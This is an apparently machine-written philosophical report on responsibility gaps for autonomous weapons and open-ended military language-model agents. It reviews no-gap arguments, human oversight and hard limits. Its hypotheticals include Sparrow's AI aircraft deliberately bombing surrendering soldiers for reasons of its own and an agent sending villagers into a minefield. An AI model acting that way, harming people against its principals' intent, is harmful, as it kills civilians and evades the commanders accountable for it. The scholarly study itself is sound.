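# Do arguments against a responsibility gap hold for open-ended military AI agents?

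## The responsibility gap, the replies to it, and what they assume about the weapon

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes a wrongful harm for which no person can fairly bear responsibility, though a person who had done the same thing would be responsible. This is roughly the definition in Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), which requires that the machine be able to make and carry out decisions but unable to be responsible for them. A flood that kills people therefore doesn't create a responsibility gap, because a flood can't make decisions.

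The usual example is the autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has switched it on. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), which discusses lethal autonomous weapons systems, cites a United Nations report that a Kargu-2 drone may have hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya with no data link to its operator. If a programmer had deliberately set such a drone on civilians, it would be easy to identify the culprit. For Oimann, the hard cases are those where the weapon does harm even though no human acted carelessly or with bad intent.

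Philosophers disagree about the hard cases. Some hold that these cases leave a responsibility gap and that armed forces should therefore not use such weapons. Others offer no-gap arguments, which hold either that some person or group is always responsible for the harm or that any harm for which nobody is responsible is of an ordinary and tolerable kind. Both camps mostly had in mind a weapon with one job, such as destroying tanks. Armed forces now also want agents built on large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, for open-ended work. Davidovic (2026) reports in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that the AI strategy the US Department of Defense issued in January 2026 plans for agents from campaign planning through the targeting chain, the steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. Whether the no-gap arguments work for such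 agents depends on what they assumed about the weapon.

### Two arguments for a gap

Accounts of moral responsibility usually require that a person had control over what happened and either knew the relevant facts or was at fault for not knowing them. Responsibility can also be weaker or stronger. A person is answerable for a decision if they owe others an explanation for it, and blameworthy if they did wrong in making it. A commander who reasonably orders a strike can be answerable for it without being blameworthy.

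*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave the gap its name, in an argument about machines in general. It starts from how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. An operating manual describes what a device will do in normal use. An operator who switches the device on and follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results, but if the device departs from the manual, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. The manual can be tacit. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode.

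Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores a picture of each stretch of ground it crosses, with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to choose later routes. The rover drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the rover chose its route from experience it gathered on Mars after the programmer's work was finished. Similarly, an elevator that learns a building's traffic might strand an executive for half an hour, and its manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this. Such systems learn by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machines to be responsible for what they do, and thinks it unrealistic to expect society to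 give these machines up.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the argument to war. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Sparrow rules out a malfunction. The aircraft fully knows the situation and acts for reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that the bombing would frighten onlookers. A human who did this would face a war-crimes charge.

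The designers deserve blame if they were negligent, but they may not have been. If they warned buyers that the system could attack the wrong target, whoever sends it into battle takes on responsibility for that risk. A system that learns from its surroundings will also make choices that its designers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the designers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

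Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Long-range artillery also sometimes lands off target, and the officer who orders the fire accepts that risk. Sparrow grants that the comparison may be close enough if a weapon's autonomy means only that it is unpredictable. But the weapons Sparrow has in mind choose their own targets. The officer's orders influence what they do but don't fully determine it, and at some point it becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible for the weapons' choices.

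The only remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine. To be responsible, it would have to be open to punishment, and punishment only makes sense for something whose suffering people would take seriously. A machine like that would be a moral person, so there would be no point in sending it to war in place of a soldier.

Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes no one is to blame for a death. He objects to weapons that, by their nature, make it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths they cause, because soldiers owe their enemies at least that someone be responsible for the decision to kill them.

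It is doubtful that a language-model agent has reasons and ends of its own in Sparrow's sense, but it can still be hard to predict, which makes the concession about artillery important. If the agent's autonomy consists only in being unpredictable, the dispute is over whether it is unpredictable in the way a shell is. Sparrow also saw that human approval would not settle who is responsible. For example, a fighter pilot may fire based on icons that an AI has drawn from radar data, making the final decision with information that came almost entirely from the machine.

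### Four families of reply

Himmelreich holds that the deployer, the person or body that decides to field the system, controls a risk even without controlling which target the weapon hits. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, divide responsibility among engineers, regulators and users according to the part each plays in making the system reliable enough. A third group of writers treats the machine as a tool that only carries out earlier human decisions. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose that someone of high enough standing accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do.

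The reply from risk rejects the control condition. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, considers a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car at that moment but is still responsible, the chapter argues, because he knew of the danger and chose to drive. Sparrow had likened autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions of a sort but cannot answer for them. The chapter replies that an officer who arms a child knows that something terrible may follow, and that most people would hold the officer responsible. Without the control condition, responsibility depends more on the knowledge condition, and the chapter accepts that there may be a gap after all if the results of using a system are unforeseeable.

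Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, argues for the tool view with a dilemma. If the weapon is a genuine agent, it is itself responsible. If it is not, responsibility falls on the people who programmed and fielded it, to the extent that they knew or should have known what harm they were contributing to and could have acted otherwise. Harm that no rational person could have foreseen is an accident, like any other unforeseeable equipment failure. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) also supports the tool view, arguing that the weapon's components work "within human-defined parameters" and that talk of autonomous agents hides the people who authorised their use.

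For a weapon with a narrow task, Robillard's clause about accidents covers freak events. But the wider the range of things a system might do, the more of the harm it causes could count as accidental. Sparrow's complaint about weapons that typically leave nobody responsible would then apply again.

Oimann and the handbook chapter both distinguish the responsibility gap from the "problem of many hands", in which several people are responsible and the difficulty is saying how much each is. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 and nearly 200 people died, for example, someone had left doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Writing about AI agents tends to treat the two problems as one. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), for instance, describes a responsibility gap for agents that may have no human operator and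 warns in the same discussion that responsibility may become too diffuse to be effective, but only the missing operator suggests a gap in the strict sense.

### The boundedness premise

Several of these replies rely on the assumption that the deployer knows and accepts a limited set of things the system might do. This report calls that assumption the boundedness premise, a term that does not appear in the replies themselves. Some of the replies may not need it.

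The handbook chapter comes closest to stating this assumption. The user of an autonomous weapon cannot know whether, when or where an accident will happen, "but the kinds of accidents that can happen are not unlimited". A weapon may kill civilians or wreck their houses, for example, and its user ought to know this. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry*, describes the weapon itself as limited. One programmed to hunt enemy tanks attacks only targets in that category, though nobody can say which tank it will attack, where or when. The philosopher Seumas Miller argues more cautiously that unpredictability need not rule out acceptable use "under some restricted conditions".

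The premise can contain three separate claims:

1. The system's possible behaviours are limited.
2. The deployer knows what they are.
3. The deployer knows how likely they are.

Artillery meets all three conditions. A shell either hits or misses its target, the gunners know this, and test firings show how widely the shells scatter. A tank-hunting weapon might meet the first two conditions but not the third if nobody has measured how often it mistakes a bus for a tank.

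Leveringhaus's case against the gap requires little knowledge of what the weapon will do. The people who field it know that it is likely to do something unforeseen, and by fielding it anyway they impose a risk on everyone in the area. That makes them answerable even if their list of its behaviours is incomplete. It is harder to establish whether they are blameworthy. Leveringhaus says that imposing the risk may be reasonable or reckless, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell which without some idea of the odds. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) makes a similar division. It rejects the charge that AI erases accountability, since a record of what the system considered is evidence for holding a commander to account, and it locates the ethical problem in behaviour that may not be predictable enough.

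Matthias would not accept the third claim as a substitute for the other two. He writes in a footnote that 97% of elevators may operate within 1% of their best performance, but that this guarantees nothing about the machine that goes wrong, and so does not help with the question of responsibility. Simpson and Müller disagree, and base their account on required reliability.

The second claim also faces the difficulty of how finely to describe a behaviour. If the description is coarse enough, every system has a short list of possible behaviours, because it either wrongs someone or it doesn't. Criminal law has not settled a similar question about recklessness. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, a commentary on work by the legal scholar Neha Jain, describes a disagreement over whether a commander must have recognised the risk to a particular group of people or only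 a general risk of collateral damage. If the general risk is enough, recklessness is easier to show. But a reasonable commander always foresees some risk from an autonomous weapon, and Danaher doubts that this alone should count as negligence. A no-gap argument that relies on the coarse description has the same problem, because "something bad may happen" is true of nearly any weapon, so a deployer learns very little from it about this one.

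### What a language-model agent is

A large language model on its own only produces text. A language-model agent, as Davidovic describes it, connects the model to tools such as databases, search and code it can run, and keeps a memory of past steps. The model takes in the goal and the situation, plans some steps, uses a tool, checks the result, and repeats this process until it assesses the goal as met, with little or no human input in between. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the coordinating software, the model and the tools as independent, each with its own author. Anyone dividing responsibility among the engineers may therefore have to start with three groups of them.

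Bank fraud, which Davidovic mentions in a footnote, is a convenient example. A conventional program might raise an alarm whenever a card is used in two countries within an hour. With an agent, an investigator could type a request to check whether someone has taken over a customer's account. The agent might pull the recent payments, notice an unfamiliar phone, look up where the phone has been, find that its location conflicts with the customer's usual habits, and query a credit bureau to settle the conflict. Nobody wrote down that sequence beforehand, and if the investigator then asked whether a dozen accounts belonged to one fraud ring, the agent would work out a different one.

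Earlier systems could not do this because developers had to code their goals before deployment. Developers could program an alert for an object crossing a perimeter or a battery running low, but on Davidovic's account a commander had no effective way to give the system a new goal halfway through an operation. An agent takes its goal in ordinary language, breaks it into sub-goals, and reorders or replaces these as the situation changes. Such a system is open-ended, meaning that nobody can list all its possible tasks and behaviours before using it. The list would have to include every order that someone might type and every plan that the model might make in response. Matthias's rover became unpredictable by learning in the field, but an agent can be open-ended even if its model never changes after delivery, because its orders, incoming data and memory keep changing.

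Engineers can restrict what an open-ended agent does by imposing a hard limit, which is a restriction enforced outside the language model, such as a geographic boundary or a withheld permission to fire. If the bank's agent can write reports but cannot freeze accounts, the worst it can do directly is write a false report. Any further harm depends on what the fraud investigator does with the report, and much military use works the same way. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, objects to treating military AI as a single automated weapon when armed forces mostly combine people and machines in teams. An agent in such a team may draft a plan, direct a sensor or coordinate a group of drones, and several human decisions may lie between its output and the harm. Whether the no-gap reply holds for each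 of these uses depends on which of the three claims fails there and whether the reply needs that claim.

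## A patrol drone: responsibility for taking a risk

Himmelreich builds his reply to the gap argument around a case in which a commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone mistakes a column of soldiers who are trying to surrender for legitimate targets and bombs them. This case is milder than Sparrow's version, in which the aircraft knows that the soldiers want to surrender and bombs them anyway.

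According to the gap argument, people are responsible only for what they control, and the commander didn't control the bombing because the drone chose the target. Himmelreich grants both points, the first for the sake of argument. But the commander did control whether the people in the region faced any risk from the drone. Himmelreich argues that this is enough control for the commander to be responsible for taking the risk.

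### What the commander controls

On Himmelreich's definition, a commander controls whether an outcome occurs if:

1. there is an order that the commander can give;
2. the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations in which the commander gave the order;
3. the outcome would not occur in any relevantly similar situation in which the commander did not give it.

An order here is any instruction that the machine can interpret. Raising the chance of an outcome isn't enough for control, because the outcome must also fail to occur without the order. Himmelreich doesn't specify which situations count as relevantly similar, and he offers the conditions as sufficient but not necessary for control. He deliberately chose a demanding definition so that, if the commander has control under it, defenders of the gap can't object that the reply depends on a weak definition.

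In the simplest case, Command 1, the commander orders the drone to bomb a certain compound at a certain time, and it does. A reliable drone would bomb the compound if the commander ordered it to and not otherwise, so the commander controls whether the drone bombs it.

Command 2 is closer to the patrol. The commander sends the drone over a large region to attack legitimate targets and then loses contact with it. The drone spots a target that it must attack immediately or not at all, attacks, and turns out to be right about the target. The commander did not control the bombing of this particular target, because in a similar situation the same order might have led the drone to bomb a different target or return without bombing anything.

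The commander did control a more general result, that either some target is bombed or none is. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome. One of the possibilities it covers is the bombing of the particular target, which he calls a particular outcome.

Taken literally, "some target is bombed or none is" is always true, even when the drone never leaves its hangar. The outcome would then fail the third condition, because it would hold without any order. Himmelreich avoids this by including the deployment in the outcome, so that the drone is on patrol and bombs some target or none. But that is true whenever the drone is on patrol, so controlling this outcome is the same as controlling whether the drone goes out. This counts as control over a *risk* only because of the further fact that the drone might bomb someone if it goes out and can't if it stays in its hangar.

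Many people will still want to say that the commander is responsible for the bombing that actually happened. Himmelreich sets out the difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. The commander does not control whether the drone bombs this particular target.
2. Responsibility requires control.
3. The commander is responsible for the bombing of this particular target.

Philosophers have rejected each of these claims. A looser definition of control would make the first claim false. Believers in moral luck reject the second because they think people can be responsible for results they didn't control. Philosophers who trace responsibility back to an earlier act that the person did control, such as getting drunk before driving, also reject it. Himmelreich rejects the third claim and holds the commander responsible for the risk but not for the particular bombing.

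He tries to make this easier to accept with a case called Random Killing. A killer has two captives and a machine that will kill exactly one of them at random. The killer switches it on and the first captive dies. The killer controlled whether one of them would die but not which one, and nobody would accept that lack of control as a defence. Himmelreich concludes that control over the general outcome is enough to justify the way people would treat the killer. Similarly, people can demand that the commander justify taking the risk.

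But unlike the killer, who wanted someone dead, the commander wanted to spare anyone who was not a legitimate target. In another case, Failed Rescue, a mountain-rescue commander sends rangers to fetch an injured climber who will die without help. Everyone knows the rescue is dangerous, and it fails, killing the climber and one of the rangers. The rescue commander meant well and the order had the opposite of its intended result, but the commander must still answer for deciding to attempt the rescue. Whether the commander is also blameworthy depends on facts the story leaves out, such as what evidence there was and whether the decision was negligent or reckless.

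This probably would not satisfy Sparrow, who thinks that a dead soldier's relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for the death and what that person's reasons were. He objects to anti-personnel mines partly because nobody who uses them takes responsibility for the decision about who gets killed. Yet a soldier who lays a mine controls the kind of probabilistic outcome that Himmelreich describes, since someone will step on it or nobody will. Most people would hold that soldier answerable for any deaths, which supports Himmelreich's view. The example also shows that his conclusion leaves open whether a weapon should be used at all, because someone can be fully responsible for taking a risk with a weapon that nobody ought to use.

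### Knowing the odds

Even a commander who has control may not know enough to be responsible. Himmelreich replies that anyone can foresee that a drone might bomb the wrong people, because neither humans nor machines are perfect at telling legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. He adds that people probably ought to know more when the stakes are higher or when their role involves deciding on behalf of others. He also argues that commanders will learn how likely a malfunction is, because armed forces test new weapons before they field them. He doesn't consider this reply conclusive, but thinks it makes a responsibility gap due to ignorance less likely than people suppose.

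He also cites Sparrow's concession that the officer remains responsible, as with long-range artillery, if the weapon is merely unpredictable. Sparrow thinks it is odd to describe a "smart" weapon this way. If autonomy were only unpredictability, more autonomous weapons should be less likely to hit their intended targets, but armed forces want such weapons because they expect them to be more accurate. Sparrow infers that autonomy must be something more, a capacity to choose otherwise, and admits that the nature of this capacity remains "somewhat mysterious".

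If a drone could form the intention to kill people who have surrendered, the chance that it would do so is one more risk the commander takes by sending it out, so Himmelreich doesn't need to explain how it could form that intention. This seems right about the commander's control. It is less convincing about the commander's knowledge, because a trial that counts how often a drone mistakes buses for tanks may provide no evidence of how often it would attack a bus it had correctly identified.

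Himmelreich's answer on knowledge relies on the boundedness premise. Its first step assumes that the commander can name the kind of harm to expect, and its second assumes that someone has measured how likely that harm is. Both assumptions are reasonable for a drone with one job. His definition of control doesn't rely on the premise, since it doesn't require the commander to know anything about what the drone might do.

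### From "some target or none" to "anything"

Suppose the armed force now connects the drone to a language-model agent, and the commander types an order to keep a mountain road safe for two weeks. Besides flying the drone, the agent can search intelligence reports, message other units and broadcast warnings to the villages along the road. It might still bomb the wrong people, but it might also tell villagers to leave by a track that crosses a minefield, report the road as closed and cause an ambulance to turn back, or send an artillery unit the wrong coordinates. Nobody who tested the patrol drone had to consider these other harms, and a longer list would still leave some out.

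The probabilistic outcome has to cover all of this, so "the drone bombs some target or none" becomes "the agent bombs someone, misdirects someone, does some other harm, or does none". At the extreme, it becomes "anything may happen". The commander still controls this outcome on Himmelreich's definition, provided that the outcome includes the deployment. But the description no longer excludes anything, so the commander controls only whether the agent is running.

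In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) argues that this much control is enough. The example is an automated car factory that does nothing until a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car to do without it. Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything, because they only carried out a program that someone else started. The same is true of a factory that can make any object its user names, since it too does nothing until someone presses the button. For Sparrow's commander, Calderonio argues, control now lies "in the single act of pressing the start button". Without that act there would have been no harm, and the commander could foresee that an autonomous weapon might make errors. Calderonio concludes that the commander can be open to moral blame.

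The argument's weak point is in the factory story itself. Calderonio concedes that holding the person at the button entirely responsible for the redesigned car, especially if it turns out to be dangerous, "may be too much", because that person could neither foresee nor control the redesign. It is hard to see why the commander should bear more responsibility than the factory operator, unless the commander knows more about what the machine may do. The added responsibility would then come from that knowledge rather than from pressing the button.

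A case from *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm* (Burri 2020) supports the same point. A homeowner comes home at nine every evening and turns on the hall light. One evening, through an extraordinary series of coincidences, flipping the switch will cause a flash of lightning in a nearby house and kill the neighbour. The homeowner controls a probabilistic outcome too, namely that the switch gets flipped and either kills someone or doesn't. If control over such an outcome were enough for responsibility, the homeowner would be responsible for taking a risk with the neighbour's life, which is absurd.

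Burri compares the homeowner with a careful driver whose well-maintained car suddenly veers towards a pedestrian. Many philosophers think that the driver could foresee the danger and the homeowner couldn't, but it is difficult to say why. If "foreseeable" means that the harm would come as no surprise, neither could foresee it, since both would rightly have been astonished. If it means that the harm was conceivable, both could, since one can always imagine an ordinary act ending in disaster. Burri calls this the Foreseeability Dilemma. The proposed way out is to ask whether people may engage in the activity only if they observe certain duties of care. Driving is such an activity, since drivers have to be trained, sober and awake, but turning on the hall light is not.

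A commander who knows only that "anything may happen" can foresee harm only in the sense that it is conceivable, and so is in the same position as the homeowner. Under Burri's test, however, the commander is like the driver, because nobody thinks a commander may send out an armed drone without taking precautions, whatever software flies it. The commander therefore imposes a foreseeable risk even if nobody can list what the agent might do.

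It is less clear what those duties of care require. Drivers know what they have to do because car crashes have been happening for over a century, and most driving rules respond to a familiar kind of crash. There is no such record for an agent that gets new orders every week. Some precautions don't need one, however. If the armed force removes the drone's bombs, the agent can't bomb anyone with it, whatever plan it makes. A hard limit like this removes a possibility from the probabilistic outcome without anyone having to predict the agent's behaviour. Each limit also gives the commander control over something more definite than whether the agent is switched on. But removing the bombs doesn't prevent the artillery from receiving the wrong coordinates.

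### An agent that runs without a fresh order

The third condition in Himmelreich's definition, that the outcome would not occur without the order, suits a patrol that begins when someone orders it and ends when the drone lands. Other systems run all the time. Suppose that the road agent proves useful and is kept running for a year instead of two weeks. In the seventh month, it sends the villagers into the minefield. The officer on duty that day gave no order, and the harm occurred without one. If the order has to come from that officer on that day, the condition fails.

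One could reply that fielding the agent was the order. Himmelreich uses "order" loosely enough for this, and the condition holds for whoever made that decision, because without it there would have been no agent to mislead the villagers. But this reply makes responsibility depend on a decision made seven months earlier. The person who made it may have moved to another post. Since then, the agent has received new instructions and built up a memory, and the villages may have filled with refugees. The original deployer took a risk, but it is questionable whether it was the same risk that the agent poses in these changed circumstances.

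A better reply uses the same definition in reverse. The officer on duty can end the risk from the agent by ordering it to stop, and therefore controls whether the risk continues. So does each later officer who takes over the post. This reply works only if the officer knows that the agent is running, has the authority to switch it off, and can do so in practice.

In a footnote, Himmelreich also limits his claim to commanders who have a real choice between deploying the weapon and not deploying it, where only deployment carries a risk of harm. After a year, convoys may depend on the agent's warnings, and switching it off might lead to deaths on the road. Both options then carry a risk, so his claim doesn't cover the case. The officer is still just as answerable, since the rescue commander in Failed Rescue had no safe option either. But the officer has to explain why one risk was better than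 the other, and it helps to know roughly how large each risk is.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, try to give the person in charge more to do than start and stop the agent. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence around the clock, at dozens of items an hour. If she approved every message, the agent would be pointless, and if she only looked at overall patterns, she would notice some harms too late. They propose that she write down in advance what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations matter and when it must ask her. She then repeatedly inspects what it did and revises these instructions. At every inspection, she renews her decision to field the agent, with the latest evidence available to her. An officer who never looked at the road agent's messages would have left it running without knowing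 what it did.

The same paper warns that written instructions and inspection records can create an "illusion of control" if people treat them as a formality. Its account of responsibility covers only a single person supervising agents, and excludes cases where several people share the supervision or an institution is in charge. Armed forces usually involve both. Himmelreich likewise assumes that officers' areas of command don't overlap, and leaves open what changes when decisions come from a complex organisation.

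### How improbable can a harm be?

Himmelreich ends with another open question: how improbable can a particular outcome be and still belong to the probabilistic outcome? His definition of control sets no minimum probability. If the drone would bomb a wedding once in a million patrols, the bombing counts as something that might follow from the order, just as a mistake the drone makes every week does.

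If a harm can count as part of the risk however small its chance, the commander is responsible for taking the risk of every conceivable harm, which is the same problem as in the homeowner case. Setting a minimum chance makes the result depend on how finely one describes the harms. For example, a rule might count a harm only if its chance is at least one in ten thousand per mission. If an agent can cause a thousand different harms, each with a chance of one in a hundred thousand, none of them counts. According to the rule, its commander took no risk, even though about one mission in a hundred would end in harm.

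The patrol drone has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the chance that it hits this particular house by mistake is tiny, while the chance that it hits some house may not be. The natural solution is to apply the minimum to broad kinds of harm, such as the death of civilians, and ignore how the harm comes about. This fits well with Himmelreich's view that the commander answers for the general outcome and not the particular one. It also means that a bizarre route to a civilian death doesn't excuse anyone. The harm to the villagers in the minefield is part of the risk the commander took, even if nobody thought of the broadcast.

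Testers could estimate the total chance of civilian deaths without a complete list of behaviours if the commander's future orders resembled the test missions. They could run the agent on ten thousand missions and count the deaths. But an open-ended agent is useful precisely because people can give it orders that nobody thought of before. Simpson and Müller's account faces the same difficulty because it depends on whether a system reaches a required level of reliability.

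### Answerable, and perhaps blameworthy

The deployer can still be answerable if the odds are unknown. In Himmelreich's argument, the commander owes an explanation for taking a risk, and a commander who didn't know how large the risk was still owes one that includes this fact.

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener offers a way to reach the same conclusion without relying on foresight. On this view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that type. Kiener's example is a lorry driver who runs over a child without being negligent or able to foresee it. The parents may still demand that the driver explain what happened and give some assurance of having taken care. A driver who dismissed the accident as bad luck would wrong them a second time. Kiener calls this answerability "strict" because it doesn't require fault.

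This has a clear advantage for open-ended agents, because the duty covers types of harm. A commander's duty to protect civilians doesn't depend on how civilians might die, so it applies to the minefield even without the boundedness premise.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can't be answerable for what they had no opportunity to avoid, which includes unforeseeable harms. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply that the person had an opportunity earlier, when they could have taken precautions against that type of harm. This seems convincing for an officer who could have withheld the agent's access to the village loudspeakers. But Baum and colleagues limit the claim to harms that the person's role required them to guard against. If the agent did something far outside anyone's role, the person in charge could fairly reply that it wasn't their job to prevent it. That will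 rarely happen with a narrow weapon. The more kinds of task an agent takes on, the more likely it is to cause a harm that no role covers, unless the armed force assigns someone a duty to guard against whatever the agent does.

Kiener's and Himmelreich's accounts also differ about luck. Suppose two officers field identical agents with the same precautions, and only one of the agents kills someone. For Himmelreich, the officers took the same risk, so they are equally responsible whatever the outcome. For Kiener, only one of them caused a death and must answer to the victim's family.

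Blame requires more, because the knowledge condition applies again. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks 2024) points out that people are not to blame if they have an excuse, such as ignorance through no fault of their own. They can still be indirectly to blame if they could have prevented the harm earlier, as someone who caused an accident while drunk could have stayed sober.

The knowledge condition gives a usable test for the patrol drone. If trials show that the drone attacks the wrong people once in ten thousand patrols, others can judge whether the patrol was worth that risk, and blame the commander if it clearly wasn't. If the risk was reasonable, nobody is blameworthy for the soldiers' deaths, so harm without blame is possible even with a narrow weapon.

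Nobody has such a figure for the road agent. A deployer who skipped the available trials, or ignored their results, is blameworthy in the ordinary way. Blame is harder to settle if the deployer did everything anyone knew how to do and fielded the agent without knowing the odds. The ignorance may be blameless, since nobody else knew the odds either. But the deployer knew that the odds were unknown and chose to field a potentially lethal system anyway. If the standard of knowledge rises with the stakes, as Himmelreich suggests, that choice can be reckless. Baum and colleagues similarly hold that people should put off fielding an agent they can't properly oversee.

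But the choice isn't always reckless. If the alternative was leaving the convoys without warning on a road where ambushes were killing people every week, a reasonable officer might have taken the chance. It would be hard to show afterwards whether the officer was right without knowing the odds. This problem would be even harder for criminal courts. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, notes that command responsibility requires information pointing to the type of violation that occurred, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly ties legal responsibility for a chosen machine to foreseeable risks.

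Whether this leaves a responsibility gap depends on which kind of responsibility is missing. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define a gap as a case where a machine does something for which blame is fitting and no human can be blamed. They deny that such gaps exist, because either someone is to blame indirectly or the harm was an accident. They worry instead that people field machines whose lack of control exposes others to unacceptable risks. In the case of the road agent, nobody may be able to say whether the harm was an accident or someone is indirectly to blame. The villagers' families can demand an explanation from the officer who left the agent running, but without some estimate of the odds they can't tell whether that decision was reckless.

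## The bridge and the drug: responsibility under a required level of reliability

Calling a commander's risk reckless requires a standard for how much risk is acceptable. Simpson and Müller want public authorities to set that standard before anyone fields an autonomous weapon. People could then assign blame for a wrongful killing as they do when a bridge collapses or a medicine harms a patient, by asking who failed to do their part in meeting the standard. Simpson's project page at the Blavatnik School of Government presents regulation as a "fourth option" besides Sparrow's three candidates (the designers, the commander and the machine).

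### A bridge and a malaria drug

Engineers can't build a bridge to survive everything. In Simpson and Müller's example, the bridge has to last 100 years at temperatures between −20°C and +50°C, survive an earthquake of magnitude 5.0 and carry vehicles of up to 5 tons. A system's tolerance level, as they use the term, is how reliable it must be under stated conditions of use. Setting it is partly a moral decision, because someone has to weigh the price of a stronger bridge against the value of having one, the expected harm from a collapse and who would suffer it.

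If the bridge collapses and kills people, someone may have failed in their duty. A driver who crossed it in a 7-ton truck is responsible, and so is an engineer who put too much sand in the concrete, probably along with the official who inspected it. If the engineer met the legal standard and had no reason to suspect it was too lax, the responsibility is public. But rainfall expected only once in 300 years may also cause the collapse, by pushing more water against the piers than the standard required them to withstand. Building for that would have used resources that could do more good elsewhere, so the deaths are nobody's fault.

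A single failure reveals much less about a drug. Suppose that mefloquine, which protects against malaria, ought to cause hallucinations in no more than 1 patient in 1,000. Andy takes it and hallucinates. Only the record of many other patients could show whether the drug meets that standard. Simpson and Müller hold the company responsible for Andy's hallucinations either way, because it knowingly sells something that can cause serious harm, and they think it may owe compensation. But if the drug meets the standard, the company is answerable but not blameworthy, because it did everything that morality required. Simpson (2014), in *Killer robot drones are like drugs*, had assigned the company less responsibility, holding only the body that approves a medicine responsible for its overall results.

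The bridge's standard lists the conditions in which it must not fail, while the drug's standard allows a certain rate of failure even in normal use. A weapon needs both kinds of standard, since someone has to decide where and against what a force may use it, and how often it may attack the wrong people there. An allowed failure rate is harder to apply to a particular victim. If 3 patients in 1,000 hallucinate instead of 1, the company has sold a substandard drug, but nobody can say which of the three would not have hallucinated on a drug that met the standard. Families of people killed by a substandard weapon could face the same difficulty.

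### Dividing the blame for a killing

Simpson and Müller argue that public authorities must regulate the weapon's design, engineers must build it to the tolerance level, and commanders must use it only within specified parameters. Each is to blame for unjust killings that result from neglecting their own duty. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, describes commanders who have ninety seconds to decide on target recommendations, and must take responsibility for them, when the recommendations come from AI that they "neither built nor reviewed". According to the article, the Australian defence department's AI policy of March 2026 sets out principles but doesn't yet define an operational standard. On Simpson and Müller's view, the authorities could be to blame for some of the mistakes that result from not setting one.

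Now suppose that everyone does their duty. Simpson and Müller imagine a permissible weapon that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. If it attacks 500 combatants and kills five civilians, nobody is to blame for the five deaths. They call this a blameworthiness gap and accept it. The civilians had a right not to be killed, but overriding a right isn't always wrong. Diverting a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one may be permissible, even though the one worker had a right to life too.

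Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, adds that such cases must be rare for the technology to be acceptable. It isn't obvious whether this means rare among all the people attacked or rare among wrongful killings. In the example, they are about 1 in 100 of the people attacked, but all of the wrongful killings if the weapon is well made and correctly used. Sparrow objected that autonomous weapons would typically leave nobody responsible for the deaths they cause. Careful regulation increases the share of those deaths for which nobody is to blame, because it first removes the ones caused by negligence. Müller can reply that many wartime killings already lack a culprit, and that weapons that record everything they do would make it easier to find one. Simpson and Müller can also point out that someone remains answerable for fielding the weapon.

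### Two conditions on the risk

For Simpson and Müller, the main moral question is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly, not whether someone is responsible for every death. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes the same position. A critic could argue that fairness requires a tolerance level of zero wrongful killings, because civilians in the country under attack never agreed to the risk and the attacker uses the weapons to spare its own soldiers. Simpson and Müller compare this to a version of *The Wind in the Willows* in which only Toads have cars. The Rats, Badgers and Moles risk being run over but gain nothing from driving, so whenever one is run over, someone is to blame, usually a Toad.

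Pointing to a lower total number of deaths wouldn't answer the critic. Simpson and Müller take an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, which reduces expected deaths to 20. Another reduces them to 11, but does so by exposing one million people to five times their original risk. The second policy saves more lives but still seems unfair to the million. Lenman concludes that people who impose a risk must take precautions for the sake of each person affected, and must be able to justify those precautions to that person.

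Simpson and Müller reply that civilians may benefit as well. Villagers who live below a new dam face a danger that they didn't face before, because the dam could burst. But they are better off if this is less likely to drown them than the floods that the dam prevents. Similarly, the relevant comparison for civilians in a war is with the risk they would face from an all-human force. This leads to two conditions:

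1. The weapons must expose civilians to less risk than an all-human force would.
2. The risk must be as low as is technologically feasible.

If both hold, the attacker's soldiers gain more than the civilians do, but everyone gains something.

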